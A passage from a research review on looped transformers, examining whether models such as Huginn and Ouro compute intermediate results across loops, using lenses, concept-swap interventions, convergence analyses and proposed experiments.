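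The number of layers per hop isn't fixed either. A four-layer block that completes two or three hops per loop uses roughly one and a half to two layers per hop. Sesodia and colleagues' 2⊗16 model also used about two layers per hop in most runs, but their 4⊗8 model used about four, and their untied model exposed four nodes within five layers. A single layer can apparently be enough for a hop, and training determines how many of the available layers each hop uses.

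Loop boundaries still seem to matter when there is roughly one loop for each hop. Sesodia and colleagues probed four 4⊗8 models on four-hop questions and reported the layer at which each of 16 nodes in total became readable. Ten became readable at the last layer of a loop, compared with the four expected if nodes were spread evenly across layers. The sample is small and nodes from the same model are not independent, but the result suggests that these models often finish a hop by the end of a loop. Models that make several hops in one loop must finish some of them before the loop ends.

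Consecutive hops overlap in the hidden states. Massoli and colleagues followed the change from the fourth entity to the fifth in 1,069 chains from the fixed-loop model. The signal for the fifth grew over about three loops while the signal for the fourth remained stronger. A written chain, by contrast, switches from finding the fourth entity to finding the fifth between one token and the next.

### From 217 tokens to ordinary text

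Kohli and colleagues' long-chain models have a vocabulary of 217 tokens, made up of 200 entities, ten relations and a few special symbols. Each entity has one name, which is a single token, and the question lists the relations in the order the model needs them. The task therefore leaves out much of the reasoning that a language model has to do. To answer a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a language model has to recognise names made of several tokens, work out which relation comes first and ignore anything irrelevant. Kohli and colleagues do not expect their positive results to carry over directly and completely to large models.

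The small vocabulary also makes the experiments easier to interpret. With 200 possible entities and exactly one correct path, the experimenters know what each probe should find. Ordinary questions often allow several valid paths, and an intermediate result may have no single name, so failing to find a chain in a larger model would be harder to interpret than finding one here.

The training data may matter even more than the vocabulary. By the last stage of the fixed-loop model's training, 180,000 of its 182,000 examples were multi-hop questions, spread evenly over lengths from two to 13 hops. This mix strongly rewards a general method for following chains. Even so, the variable-loop model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn up to four hops, after which it learned longer chains quickly. Web text contains far fewer questions that a model can answer only by combining facts,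 and sometimes the combined fact appears directly in the text.

The failed first dataset is also a reason for caution. The same architecture, trained in the same way, ignored most of the chain when the last few relations were enough to guess the answer. It followed the chain only after Kohli and colleagues removed that shortcut. Sesodia and colleagues point out that, unlike general pretraining, their task has one correct node at every step and their training covers every hop length. They do not claim that the orderly progression would appear without those conditions.

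## Searching pretrained language models for intermediate results

A researcher looking for intermediate results in Huginn or Ouro, which were trained on ordinary text, first needs a task that the models can do without writing out steps. Even arithmetic on three one-digit numbers is difficult for Huginn.

### The subresult and the answer in Huginn

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on 2,000 questions from the arithmetic tests that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Each question applies two operations to three one-digit numbers, as in (9+8)*2. Huginn got 19 percent right with written steps suppressed and 16 iterations per token (68 layers in all).

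The researchers kept only the 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose subresult and answer were different single digits. In 2*3+1, for example, they tracked the digits 6 and 7. After every iteration, they applied a lens to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, sorted the vocabulary by score and recorded each digit's rank. A falling rank means that a token is moving towards the top of the list. They also tracked the word "the" as a baseline. Because each lens gives sensible output only at some layers, they used the logit lens on the third layer of the block and the coda lens on the fourth.

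Lu and colleagues expected that if Huginn reasoned step by step, the rank of the intermediate result (6) would fall first and the rank of the answer (7) would fall after a delay. Instead, both ranks fell quickly in the first few iterations, and the 7 usually ranked ahead of the 6. The expected sequence did not appear in the block's other layers either.

Lu and colleagues describe the answer as consistently ahead, but they also report that the two digits swapped places around iteration 6 in most examples, which fits this picture less well. They suggest that Huginn might be re-evaluating its answer using the subresult, and leave the question to future work. The reversal could also occur if the model predicts 7 before it computes 6, or if the two digits have nearly equal scores, so that a small change alters their order.

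### What the rank test could have missed

The filters left only easy problems. Huginn might finish a small sum within an iteration or two, so readings taken once per iteration could show both digits appearing together. Some of the 67 correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since a model that picked a digit at random would get about a tenth of the problems with one-digit answers right.

The word "the" is also a weak baseline. The prompt asks for a number and all four solved examples end in a digit, so any digit should outrank "the". When Lu and colleagues applied the coda lens to the fourth layer on 100 arithmetic questions, almost all of the top five tokens were numbers. The 6 may therefore move up the ranking only because Huginn predicts some digit. A digit that plays no part in the problem would make a better baseline. The filters also allow problems such as (5*1)+2, where the subresult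 equals a number in the question and could be copied from it. Both flaws make a subresult look more present than it is, so they don't strengthen the case for the stepwise account. However, an early rise shared by all digits could hide a later rise specific to the 6.

Averaging over 67 questions could blur when the subresult and the answer appear, but it would not easily reverse their order. If the subresult always appeared two iterations before the answer, at iteration 3 in some problems and at iteration 8 in others, the average curves would fall gradually, but the subresult's curve would still fall first. A few extreme cases could reverse the order, because ranks run to 65,536 and one very poor rank can outweigh dozens of good ones.

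The more serious limitation is that Lu and colleagues looked only at the last token of the prompt. If Massoli and colleagues had looked only there, they would have missed most of the chain in their small model. Huginn could likewise compute 2*3 at the position of the 3 and pass on only what is needed at the last position.

These readings also don't show whether Huginn uses the digits they detect. Lu and colleagues suggest patching as a next step and say that latent reasoning may be too subtle or too distributed for their tools. Their result counts against the idea that the last position holds first a 6 and then a 7 in a form the output layers can read.

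*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact research project, gives minor evidence that Huginn's answers can also change late. For 732 + 359, the coda lens gave 0 as the most likely third digit until iteration 22, then switched to the correct 9 at iteration 23. However, the token that changed was part of the answer rather than an intermediate result, and the project included no causal test.

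### What the depth law measures

The case for latent thoughts in language models was originally based on a logarithmic rule that Saunshi and colleagues fitted to accuracy, in which each doubling of effective depth adds about the same number of accuracy points.

The untied models show the same pattern. On the small tests of pure reasoning, accuracy rose from 19.4 to 33.0 percent between 4 and 8 layers, from 24.1 to 35.7 percent between 6 and 12, and from 35.7 to 47.5 percent between 12 and 24. These models have no loops that could be counted as thoughts, yet each doubling of depth added about 12 to 14 points. The law is therefore evidence about depth, whether or not the layers share weights.

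The tests also fit poorly with the idea that each loop performs one reasoning step. A typical harder item is a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?, which a person would solve in two steps, going from d to b and then reading b's value. If each loop supplied one written step, loops beyond the second should add little, but accuracy kept rising, with diminishing returns, in models with up to 12 loops. Looping also helped on factual questions that a model answers from memory, where there is no obvious chain to follow. A four-layer model got 1.8 percent of these right, compared with 6.7 percent for a four-layer block looped six times.

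Loops helped somewhat more than fresh layers on the reasoning tests, but another experiment suggests that part of that advantage comes from making the layers alike. Saunshi and colleagues trained an untied 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards the same weights. It scored 57.2 percent on the reasoning tests, compared with 47.5 percent for the same model without the penalty. Both models have 24 layers, so the gain came from the penalty and not from extra passes.

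The law also compares separately trained models, each with a fixed number of loops. It doesn't predict what happens when a user runs one trained model for more loops, which Huginn's design allows.

### Huginn with and without written steps

Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for longer on GSM8K, with eight solved examples that showed only final answers.

| Iterations per token | Effective depth | Correct without written steps (%) |
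|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.11 |
| 8 | 36 | 4.47 |
| 16 | 68 | 4.78 |
| 32 | 132 | 4.93 |
| 64 | 260 | 4.70 |
| 128 | 516 | 4.93 |
| 256 | 1,028 | 4.62 |

Increasing Huginn's iterations from 4 to 32 raised its number of correct answers by 24 on the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, and increasing its depth from 132 layers to 1,028 brought no improvement. When Huginn wrote out its steps, it scored 24.87 percent under strict scoring, which requires the expected answer format, and 38.13 percent under flexible scoring, which accepts a correct number in other formats.

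Lu and colleagues list the score with written steps under 64 iterations, but Geiping and colleagues had earlier reported the same two numbers for 32 iterations with no worked examples in the prompt. With eight worked examples, which is closer to the setup in the table, Geiping and colleagues reported 34.80 percent strict and 42.08 percent flexible. Using these scores for the comparison would widen the gap.

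The problems need only a handful of steps, so 32 iterations would be more than enough if each could replace one step of the solution. Huginn's loops evidently did not replace the written chain. But low accuracy is weaker evidence about what the model computes internally, because a model could compute the first subresult correctly in its loop, fail at the second, and still get the problem wrong.

Geiping and colleagues had made larger claims. They wrote that Huginn "improves entirely by reasoning in latent space", and that it keeps improving until it uses as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. But the GSM8K gains they plotted came from the version of the test with worked solutions, where Huginn writes out its steps and also runs the loop for every token. It solved no problems with one iteration per token, and reached the 34.80 and 42.08 percent above with 32. Those gains show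 that the loop helps Huginn write a solution, but not that it can replace the written steps. The one-iteration score also exaggerates the gain, because Huginn was rarely trained to stop so early.

Other benchmarks in the same work did not require the model to write anything. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 36.07 percent at 4 iterations to 65.21 percent at 32. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it rose from 22.95 to 38.23 percent. More iterations clearly improve accuracy within a single forward pass, but there is no agreed list of intermediate results that a researcher could look for when a model chooses a plausible continuation.

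On ARC, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contained no solved examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were the same each time, which suggests that the number of useful iterations depended on the length of the prompt as well as on the number of steps in the solution.

### Other looped models on the same problems

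Huginn is a single research model. Geiping and colleagues could do only one full training run, on a data mixture they could not test beforehand, and they skipped the usual step of lowering the learning rate at the end. In an earlier attempt, the model learned to ignore the state passed from one iteration to the next, so it predicted text equally well with one iteration and with 32.

Merin found that when Ouro-1.4B had to answer GSM8K problems directly, without written steps, its accuracy rose from 6.5 percent after one loop to 23 percent after four. Almost all of the gain came at the second loop, where Ouro also improved on benchmarks that involve no arithmetic. The gain could therefore reflect a general improvement in the model's predictions, unrelated to the steps of the problems.

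The difference between Huginn and Ouro does not show that Ouro's architecture is better at hidden reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that existing looped models differ in size, training data, tokenizer and training method as well as architecture, which confounds comparisons between them. When *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) varied the design under controlled conditions, the full Huginn design beat Ouro's on all ten benchmarks for models without specialised expert layers. Huginn's poor direct answers may owe more to how Geiping and colleagues trained it than to its kind of loop.

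*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a later looped model that comes within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K at three billion parameters, but its hidden positions were trained directly on the tokens of written solutions.

### Swapping a concept inside the loop

Accuracy and ranks cannot show that a model uses an intermediate result. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested for such use by changing intermediate results inside Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. For comparison, they ran the same tests on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 separate layers.

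The researchers use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at one layer affects the state at a later layer, averaged over many texts. From this, they calculate for each word in the vocabulary the direction in which a small change most raises that word's later score. To swap one concept for another, they move the part of the state that lies along the first word's direction to the second word's direction.

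The answer to the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" depends on Italy, which the prompt doesn't name. If a model computes Italy as an intermediate result and uses it, replacing Italy with Japan in the model's internal state should change the answer to the yen. A change to any other currency would not be evidence that the model does this.

Wang and Reid ran two tests of this kind. The first, which they call flexible generalisation, used concepts from four categories (countries, months, animals and numbers). The second used two-hop questions. The table shows how often the answer matched the new concept, and how often each model answered the two-hop questions correctly without intervention.

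| Model | Flexible generalisation | Two-hop swap | Two-hop accuracy without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80 of 192 (42%) | 47 of 90 (52%) | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| Ouro-2.6B, 4 loops | 73 of 192 (38%) | 26 of 90 (29%) | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Huginn-3.5B, 16 loops | 25 of 192 (13%) | 5 of 90 (6%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |

On the first test, Ouro's result is statistically indistinguishable from Qwen's, although Qwen has ten times as many parameters. Both looped models do worse than Qwen on the two-hop questions, and Huginn's answers rarely follow the new concept on either test.

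Huginn's weak results are partly due to its limited ability. A model that cannot answer a question has no working chain of intermediate results for the swap to change, and Wang and Reid warn against treating such failures as proof that intermediate results are absent. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered the euro, and the lens found almost no trace of Italy at any depth. But ability doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Dividing each two-hop swap rate by the model's normal accuracy gives about 82 percent for Qwen, 60 percent for Ouro and 20 percent for Huginn. This adjustment is rough because a swap can succeed on a question that the model normally gets wrong.

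The method works on Huginn in at least one setting. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept that the model had already computed and was about to output, the new word entered its top five predictions in 124 of 126 trials. Replacing a word the model is about to output is evidently much easier than replacing an intermediate concept and having the model compute a new answer from it.

Wang and Reid also removed concepts without replacing them. When they removed the direction for the concept a question was about, 72 percent of Qwen's correct answers stayed the same, as did 71 percent of Ouro's and 61 percent of Huginn's. Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed none of the correct answers. So the models depend on these directions, but they often reach the right answer without the single direction the lens identifies.

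The intervention is also broad because it changes every token position and a whole range of layers at once. If the question names the concept, swapping it this way is close to editing the question, so the answer should change to match even in a model with no hidden chain. The two-hop test is therefore a better measure of whether a model uses a bridge entity, and it is also the test on which the looped models do worse relative to Qwen.

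### When the swap has to happen

Wang and Reid limited the flexible-generalisation swap to single loops to see when the concept matters. If Ouro worked out a concept in one loop and used it in the next, a swap made between those loops should be enough to change the answer, and a swap made after the answer had formed should have no effect. They used 48 trials per category, and the table omits the numbers category, in which no swap succeeded.

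| Loops with the swap | Countries | Months | Animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 73 of 192 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 40 of 192 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 48 of 192 (25%) |

A swap in the third loop alone succeeded in 29 percent of trials. Swapping in all three loops worked best overall, but results differed by category. For countries, swapping in one loop worked almost as well as swapping in all three. For months, swapping in the second loop alone never succeeded.

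Single swaps failed for different reasons in early and late loops. After a failed swap in the second loop, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops recomputed the original concept from the context. In the fourth loop, the original answer already ranked first when the swap began, and the new answer reached a median rank of only 11.

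A chain with one step per loop would not produce these results. The successful swaps in the fourth loop show that Ouro still uses the concept to determine its answer long after an answer has formed. The failed swaps in the second loop show that later loops do not simply reuse an earlier loop's intermediate result. The countries are a partial exception, since most of their second-loop swaps persisted to the end.

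Removing a concept gave similar results. When Wang and Reid removed the concept's direction only in the second loop, Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they removed the ten word directions that best described the state in that loop, it kept only six. When they removed ten random word directions in all the affected loops, it kept 37. The second loop therefore produces something that later loops need, but it isn't confined to one replaceable concept.

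In Huginn, a word's direction is valid for only about two iterations, so Wang and Reid used several lenses and made their swaps in stretches near the end of the 16 iterations. Swapping in the last stretch alone gave the same 25 successes as swapping in the last three, while swapping in only the second-to-last gave five. These results don't clearly show whether Huginn depends on a concept only near the end, because the lens directions may not describe how the model carries the same concept over longer distances.

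Training Ouro to write out its reasoning did not make its hidden concepts easier to swap. Swaps in all three loops succeeded in 35 percent of trials on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, compared with 38 percent on the original model. Two-hop swaps succeeded in 24 percent, compared with 29 percent. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was also slightly less accurate on direct answers.

### Concepts and numbers

Wang and Reid's swaps qualify Lu and colleagues' negative result but do not overturn it. Ouro's answers can depend on a concept that the model computes but does not output, and a search for a particular order of ranks would miss that. The evidence is thin for Huginn, the model that Lu and colleagues studied, because only five of 90 two-hop swaps succeeded. The swaps also do not test whether subresults appear in order. Qwen has no loops, yet its answers follow such swaps at least as often, so success on these tests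 does not show that a loop is the unit of reasoning.

Swaps failed for numbers, the category closest to Lu and colleagues' arithmetic, in both looped models, in all 48 trials under every condition. The models may not use numbers as intermediate results in these questions, or a single word direction may poorly describe how they store a number.

Merin used a different method to look for an unwritten intermediate result in Ouro-1.4B. The problems combined two numbers, a and b, and then a third, c. Merin detected a+b in the hidden state just before the last digit of the answer. The detected value became a−b when the problem called for subtraction, so the state held more than copies of a and b. But this value accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation left after Merin removed those copies, and the test could not distinguish it from the answer with c added back. The value also did not appear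 before Ouro read c, although a running total would have.

Replacing that value with the one from another problem changed the answer's last digit as predicted in 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement. Merin had decided in advance to count a value as used only if the difference was at least ten percentage points, and as unused only if it was reliably below two. The difference was 3.7 points, so the test doesn't settle whether the model uses the value.

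Merin found no clearer sign of a carried subresult in ordinary language models. In problems where one equation gives b and the next uses b to give a, the model answered directly and correctly. Merin then replaced the entire hidden state in every layer at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer. If those positions carried b on its own, the answer should have changed to match the new b, but this happened in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. Replacing the state at one of the original number tokens changed the answer as predicted in 88 to 90 percent of pairs.

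## Refinement, repeated stages and convergence as rival accounts

Extra loops improve the answers of Huginn and Ouro, but researchers who looked inside these models have found little evidence that each loop completes a step of the solution. Researchers have given three other accounts of what the loops do.

On the refinement account, a pretrained model, like the imagined refining network, predicts the next token early and becomes more confident with each loop, without needing to form subresults. Lu and colleagues found that Huginn usually ranked the answer ahead of the subresult, which fits this account.

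The repeated-stages account holds that every loop repeats the full sequence of stages found across the layers of an untied language model. Roughly, early layers mix information between positions, middle layers build a representation of the text, and late layers turn it into a prediction. If this account is right, each layer should behave much the same way in every loop, and one loop should resemble an entire untied model.

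On the convergence account, the shared block moves the hidden states towards a state that it no longer changes. Each loop should change the hidden states less than the one before, and runs from different starting states should end in the same state.

Refinement is about the predicted token, repeated stages are about how the layers divide the work, and convergence is about how the hidden state moves. One model could fit all three accounts and still reason step by step, so the evidence for each should be checked to see whether it also fits step-by-step reasoning.

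### Fixed points and cycles

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied Ouro-1.4B, Huginn and two other models that receive the prompt again in every loop. One is Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which other researchers had converted into a looped model, and the other is Parcae-770M, which was trained with loops from the start.

A fixed point of a block S is a state X for which S(X) = X. The state still changes inside the block. After the first layer, B_1, it is B_1(X), and running the remaining layers and then B_1 again returns it to B_1(X). Each layer's output therefore has its own fixed point, and the state follows the same closed path in each loop.

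To look for such cycles, Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 loops and treated the last one as an approximate fixed point. They measured how far each layer's state was from that point in every earlier loop. Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae approached the fixed point quickly, while Ouro, trained with only four loops, kept drifting.

Once the state settles, attention has to settle too, because each loop applies the same weights to nearly the same input. Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, although its patterns drifted in later loops.

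Geiping and colleagues noticed that some of Huginn's states circle or slide steadily instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found this behaviour in about 0.02 percent of tokens on GSM8K, or 0.14 percent with a long system prompt. They chose the thresholds by eye, so the figures are uncertain, but the behaviour was rare under every setting they tried.

Convergence is weak evidence about reasoning because untrained networks can also converge. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights. Models that received the prompt repeatedly reached stable fixed points under most arrangements of the normalisation steps, while models that received it only once never did. These models had not learned to refine a guess or to reason, so any convergence must come from their architecture.

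Settling seems to help a model run for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 loops, using a number, ρ, to set how much of the old state each loop carries forward. With ρ = 0.25, the models' states and predictions stayed stable up to 128 loops, but with ρ = 1 the states kept growing and the predictions got worse. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

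### One loop compared with a whole model

To compare a loop with an untied model, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For a text of T tokens,

mixing score = (1/(T−1)) · Σ_(i=2..T) H(A_i) / log i,

where A_i is the set of attention weights that position i gives to itself and earlier positions, and H is their entropy. A score of 0 means that every position attends to a single token, and 1 means that attention is spread evenly. They plotted this score from layer to layer and correlated the profile of each loop with that of an untied model. The models with a prelude and coda kept those layers in the profile.

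| Model | Layers outside the loop | Layers in the block | Untied model for comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted Llama | 4 + 4 | 6 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae-770M | 6 + 6 | 6 | Parcae trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | none | 24 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 2 + 2 | 4 | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations overstate how closely a loop resembles a whole model. More than half of the layers in those profiles run only once, and the converted Llama inherited its layers from the model it is compared with. Blayney and colleagues describe the converted model's block as repeating only Llama's middle stages. Ouro is the cleanest test because all of its layers loop. Its correlation is moderate. It was 0.64 in the first loop, which implies an average of about 0.41 for the other three.

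Huginn doesn't fit the pattern. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its normalisation of the hidden state in every layer, which prevents the very large values that drive these stages in other models. When they removed the source of those values from the converted Llama, its stages no longer resembled those of the untied model.

The stages can repeat more than once per loop. ByteDance's team made Ouro-2.6B by duplicating the 24 layers of a smaller model, and each half of its 48-layer block resembles a complete Llama. One loop of Ouro-2.6B therefore contains two rounds of stages.

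Blayney and colleagues also measured how well each layer's state predicted the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes were most accurate on the middle layers of a loop, and the logit lens was most accurate near the end. In Ouro's later loops, the lens's accuracy fell and then recovered, so the early layers seem to turn a finished prediction back into a form the block can process. Accuracy would not fall this way if the guess simply improved from layer to layer. The predicted probabilities also did not become noticeably more concentrated from one loop to the next in any of the four models, although refinement would suggest they should.

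These attention measurements come from 256 GSM8K problems, each followed by its reference solution. The input already contained the intermediate results, so the models had little need to compute a chain of their own.

### Most tokens are decided early

Olszowiec and colleagues tracked the predictions of eight models across loops. Rather than train probes, they applied each model's own output layers after every loop, as the model would if it stopped there. The tasks included 270 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, 300 GSM8K problems and 300 short calculations such as "What is 17 + 25?".

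A token counts as decided at the first loop after which the most probable token no longer changes. Its hidden state counts as settled if it moves less than a quarter as far between the last loops as between the first ones. In the table, LoopUS is a looped conversion of Qwen3-1.7B, and Rec-OLMo is a similar conversion of OLMo-2. All figures are for tokens in the models' responses to MATH problems.

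| Model | Prompt enters | Loops run | States that settle (%) | Decided at loop 1 (%) | 90% decided by loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | start only | 6 | 10 | 82 | 3 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | start only | 6 | 40 | 83 | 2 |
| Ouro-2.6B | start only | 6 | 94 | 89 | 2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | start only | 6 | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | start only | 20 | 100 | 34 | 2 |
| Parcae-1.3B | every loop | 8 | 100 | 90 | 2 |
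| Rec-OLMo | every loop | 16 | 100 | 88 | 2 |
| Huginn | every loop | 16 | 98 | 42 | 8 |

Huginn's tokens are decided more gradually, taking 9 to 11 loops to reach 90 percent on the other tasks. Counting layers instead of loops changes the comparison, because Huginn has run only eight layers, including its prelude and coda, when it gives its first prediction. It has run 36 layers after eight loops and 48 after 11. Ouro-1.4B runs 24 layers in its first loop and Ouro-2.6B runs 48, so a token decided at loop 1 has already passed through as many layers as a conventional model has. Any steps needed to predict that token could have taken place within that loop.

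In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88 percent of the total change in the predicted distribution came after the token was decided, and the gap between the two leading tokens kept growing. This supports refinement, although it is somewhat at odds with Blayney and colleagues' finding that the distributions did not become more concentrated overall.

Harder problems barely changed these dynamics. Between the easiest and hardest of MATH's five levels, the number of leading-token changes differed by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of settled states by less than three percentage points. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the leading token changed 1.3 times on average with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

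### Carrying the prompt or reading it again

Models that re-read the prompt behave more as the convergence account predicts. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the loop's starting state. When the noise was four times as large as the state, every model that receives the prompt only once produced broken or unrelated text. Noise 50 times as large barely changed how often the re-reading models gave fluent answers or refusals. Their wording did change, so the starting state still had some effect on the output.

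The comparison is uneven because models like Ouro start from the prompt, whereas Huginn already starts from random noise. Re-reading isn't necessary for settling either. By this measure, nearly all of Ouro-2.6B's states settled, as did all of LoopUS's, which has a built-in smoothing mechanism.

The two designs also differ in whether more loops improve predictions. Olszowiec and colleagues tested next-token predictions after each loop on the prompt, where the correct token is known. Huginn's accuracy on MATH prompts rose from 45.4 to 62.0 percent and then levelled off. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy peaked at loop 3 or 4 and fell from 60.5 to 58.0 percent by loop 6, two loops more than it was trained with. The Ouro-Thinking models usually did best at loop 1 or 2. In the 1.4B version, 9.1 percent of all predictions were right after the first loop but wrong after the last, while 7.0 percent went from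 wrong to right. Refinement therefore describes how Huginn processes a prompt better than how Ouro-Thinking does.

Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models 150 prompts that stated the answer to a question before asking it, and measured how strongly the last token attended to that answer. In Ouro-1.4B, the answer received about an eighth of an even share of attention in the first loop, and about twice an even share within two more loops. Yet in all eight models, attention heads kept recognisably the same roles from loop to loop. Repeated stages can therefore hide differences between loops, because a layer can do the same kind of work in each loop while retrieving different information.

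Step-by-step reasoning could use this arrangement of repeated stages. In Kohli and colleagues' small models, the same layers retrieve one fact after another, so the stages repeat as the chain of reasoning advances.

### Later layers and the order of layers

If loops only polished an early guess, the last layers of a looped model should matter little. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, tested how much they matter in four models with an effective depth of 24 layers:

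- an ordinary untied model;
- a 4⊗6 model that loops its whole stack;
- a model that loops only a middle block of four layers, four times, between four separate layers at each end;
- a "depth-grown" model called LIDAS, which starts training with few layers and gains more by duplicating those in the middle, after which the copies can diverge.

The looped and depth-grown models relied more on their later layers than the ordinary model did. On GSM8K, their five most probable tokens at a given late layer overlapped less with the five at the final layer than the ordinary model's did. On variable-assignment problems, a tuned lens showed their accuracy still rising at depths where the ordinary model's had levelled off.

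This doesn't contradict the early decisions in Ouro, because the models Kapl and colleagues studied finish after 24 layers, the same depth at which Ouro-1.4B finishes its first loop.

The contribution of attention rose and fell every four layers in both looped models, the length of their blocks, but it did the same in LIDAS, which has no loops. LIDAS also scored highest on the small reasoning tests, with 48.0 percent, compared with 39.9 for the model with a looped middle, 34.6 for the ordinary model and 33.8 for the 4⊗6 model. Neither the repeating pattern nor the better reasoning requires a loop with shared weights.

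Kapl and colleagues then swapped layers in the middle of each model. Swapping a single layer harmed the 4⊗6 model far more than the other three, both at predicting the last word of a passage and at variable assignment. The order of its layers evidently matters, which would be surprising if each layer made a small, independent correction to a guess. The model with a looped middle was about as robust as the ordinary one. The 4⊗6 model may be fragile because the same four layers must read the input, process it and produce the output. Its sensitivity to order therefore does not show that it reasons in steps.

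### A chain of steps can also converge

A simple loop can settle into a fixed point by working through a calculation in order. Suppose its state has two slots, and each iteration re-reads the prompt 2*3+1. The first slot receives the product of 2 and 3. The second receives the first slot's value from before that iteration, plus 1. The model reads its answer from the second slot.

| After loop | First slot | Second slot |
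|---|---|---|
| Start (random) | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

This loop reaches the same fixed point from any starting state. It also computes 6 first, then uses it to compute 7. Measurements of convergence alone could not distinguish it from a loop that refines a guess.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, argue that near a fixed point, "the endpoint can stand in for the full trajectory", so a model can save memory and computation by keeping only the final state. For example, later tokens can attend to the final loop's keys and values alone. They report that this works in Huginn but makes Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K collapse. Zhu and colleagues saw almost no loss in Ouro during generation, so the two tests may have handled the prompt differently. Even when later tokens need only the final state, the model must first compute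 the states that lead to it. In the two-slot loop, later tokens would need only the 7, but the loop needs the 6 to reach it.

Huang and colleagues' own results show how an average over tokens can hide what the loops contribute. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model that loops a two-layer block, and varied the number of loops it ran over the prompt while keeping five loops for each token it generated. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

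| Loops over the prompt | Perplexity | Last word of a passage correct (%) | GSM8K correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.07 | 55.2 | 47.9 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 50.2 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 19.4 | 6.2 |

Cutting the loops from five to one raised perplexity by only 8 percent, but the model lost most of its correct answers on GSM8K. The perplexity test was less demanding because the model used the single loop on only the first half of each text. The large drop on the last-word test also suggests that the missing loops do more than carry out arithmetic steps. Even so, a small rise in perplexity can accompany a large loss of accuracy on math problems like those in GSM8K.

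The same caution applies to early decisions, because Olszowiec and colleagues' models wrote out their responses, and many tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, such as the second half of a word or a number copied from the line above. If Ouro-1.4B decides 82 percent of the tokens in a 500-token solution at loop 1, the remaining 90 could include every difficult one. A harder MATH problem may also need more tokens without making each token harder, which would explain why difficulty had so little effect on the loops.

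### Testing the accounts on harder questions

A better test would use questions that need several dependent steps and make the model answer immediately, without writing out the steps. Every prompt could list the same number of facts and differ only in how many the question requires. The model would have to be reliable on each step alone. A second set of questions would need only one step but be hard enough to produce the same error rate.

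The experimenter would then record the loop, and the layer within it, at which the answer is decided. Olszowiec and colleagues averaged this measure over whole responses, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with the number of steps in their small models. If a pretrained model works through the steps, longer chains should take more loops than equally difficult one-step questions. The number of loops would grow more slowly with chain length if the model combined steps in parallel, and might not grow at all if all the steps fitted within one loop. Under the refinement account, the number of loops should depend on the question's difficulty, not on the number of steps.

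Timing alone would not be enough, so the experimenter would also change a subresult. A single change can mislead, however. In the two-slot loop, if the 6 is replaced with a 4 after loop 3, loop 4 produces an answer of 5 but also recomputes the 6, so loop 5 returns to 7. The replacement appears to fail even though the loop uses its subresult. Wang and Reid saw a similar reversal when they swapped concepts only in Ouro's second loop. The experimenter should therefore check the answer after every loop and also hold the new value in place through the later ones. The answer should then change to the one that follows from the new value if the model uses the subresult, but not if it only refines a guess.

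The repeated-stages and convergence accounts make no prediction about either result. An experimenter could test whether loops matter as units by comparing models with the same effective depth but different block lengths, including an untied model. If progress through the chain follows the number of layers regardless of where the loops begin and end, the loop is not the unit of reasoning.

The main obstacle is finding a capable enough model. Ouro-2.6B and Huginn both failed more than half of Wang and Reid's two-hop questions. Longer chains would probably require further training on final answers, which could itself teach the model to work in steps.

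## Whether shared weights make features easier or harder to interpret

An experimenter has to find a subresult before replacing it mid-loop. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in the hidden state that represent something nameable, such as Italy or the number 6. These patterns are usually directions. Weight sharing could make features easier or harder to find and follow through a model.

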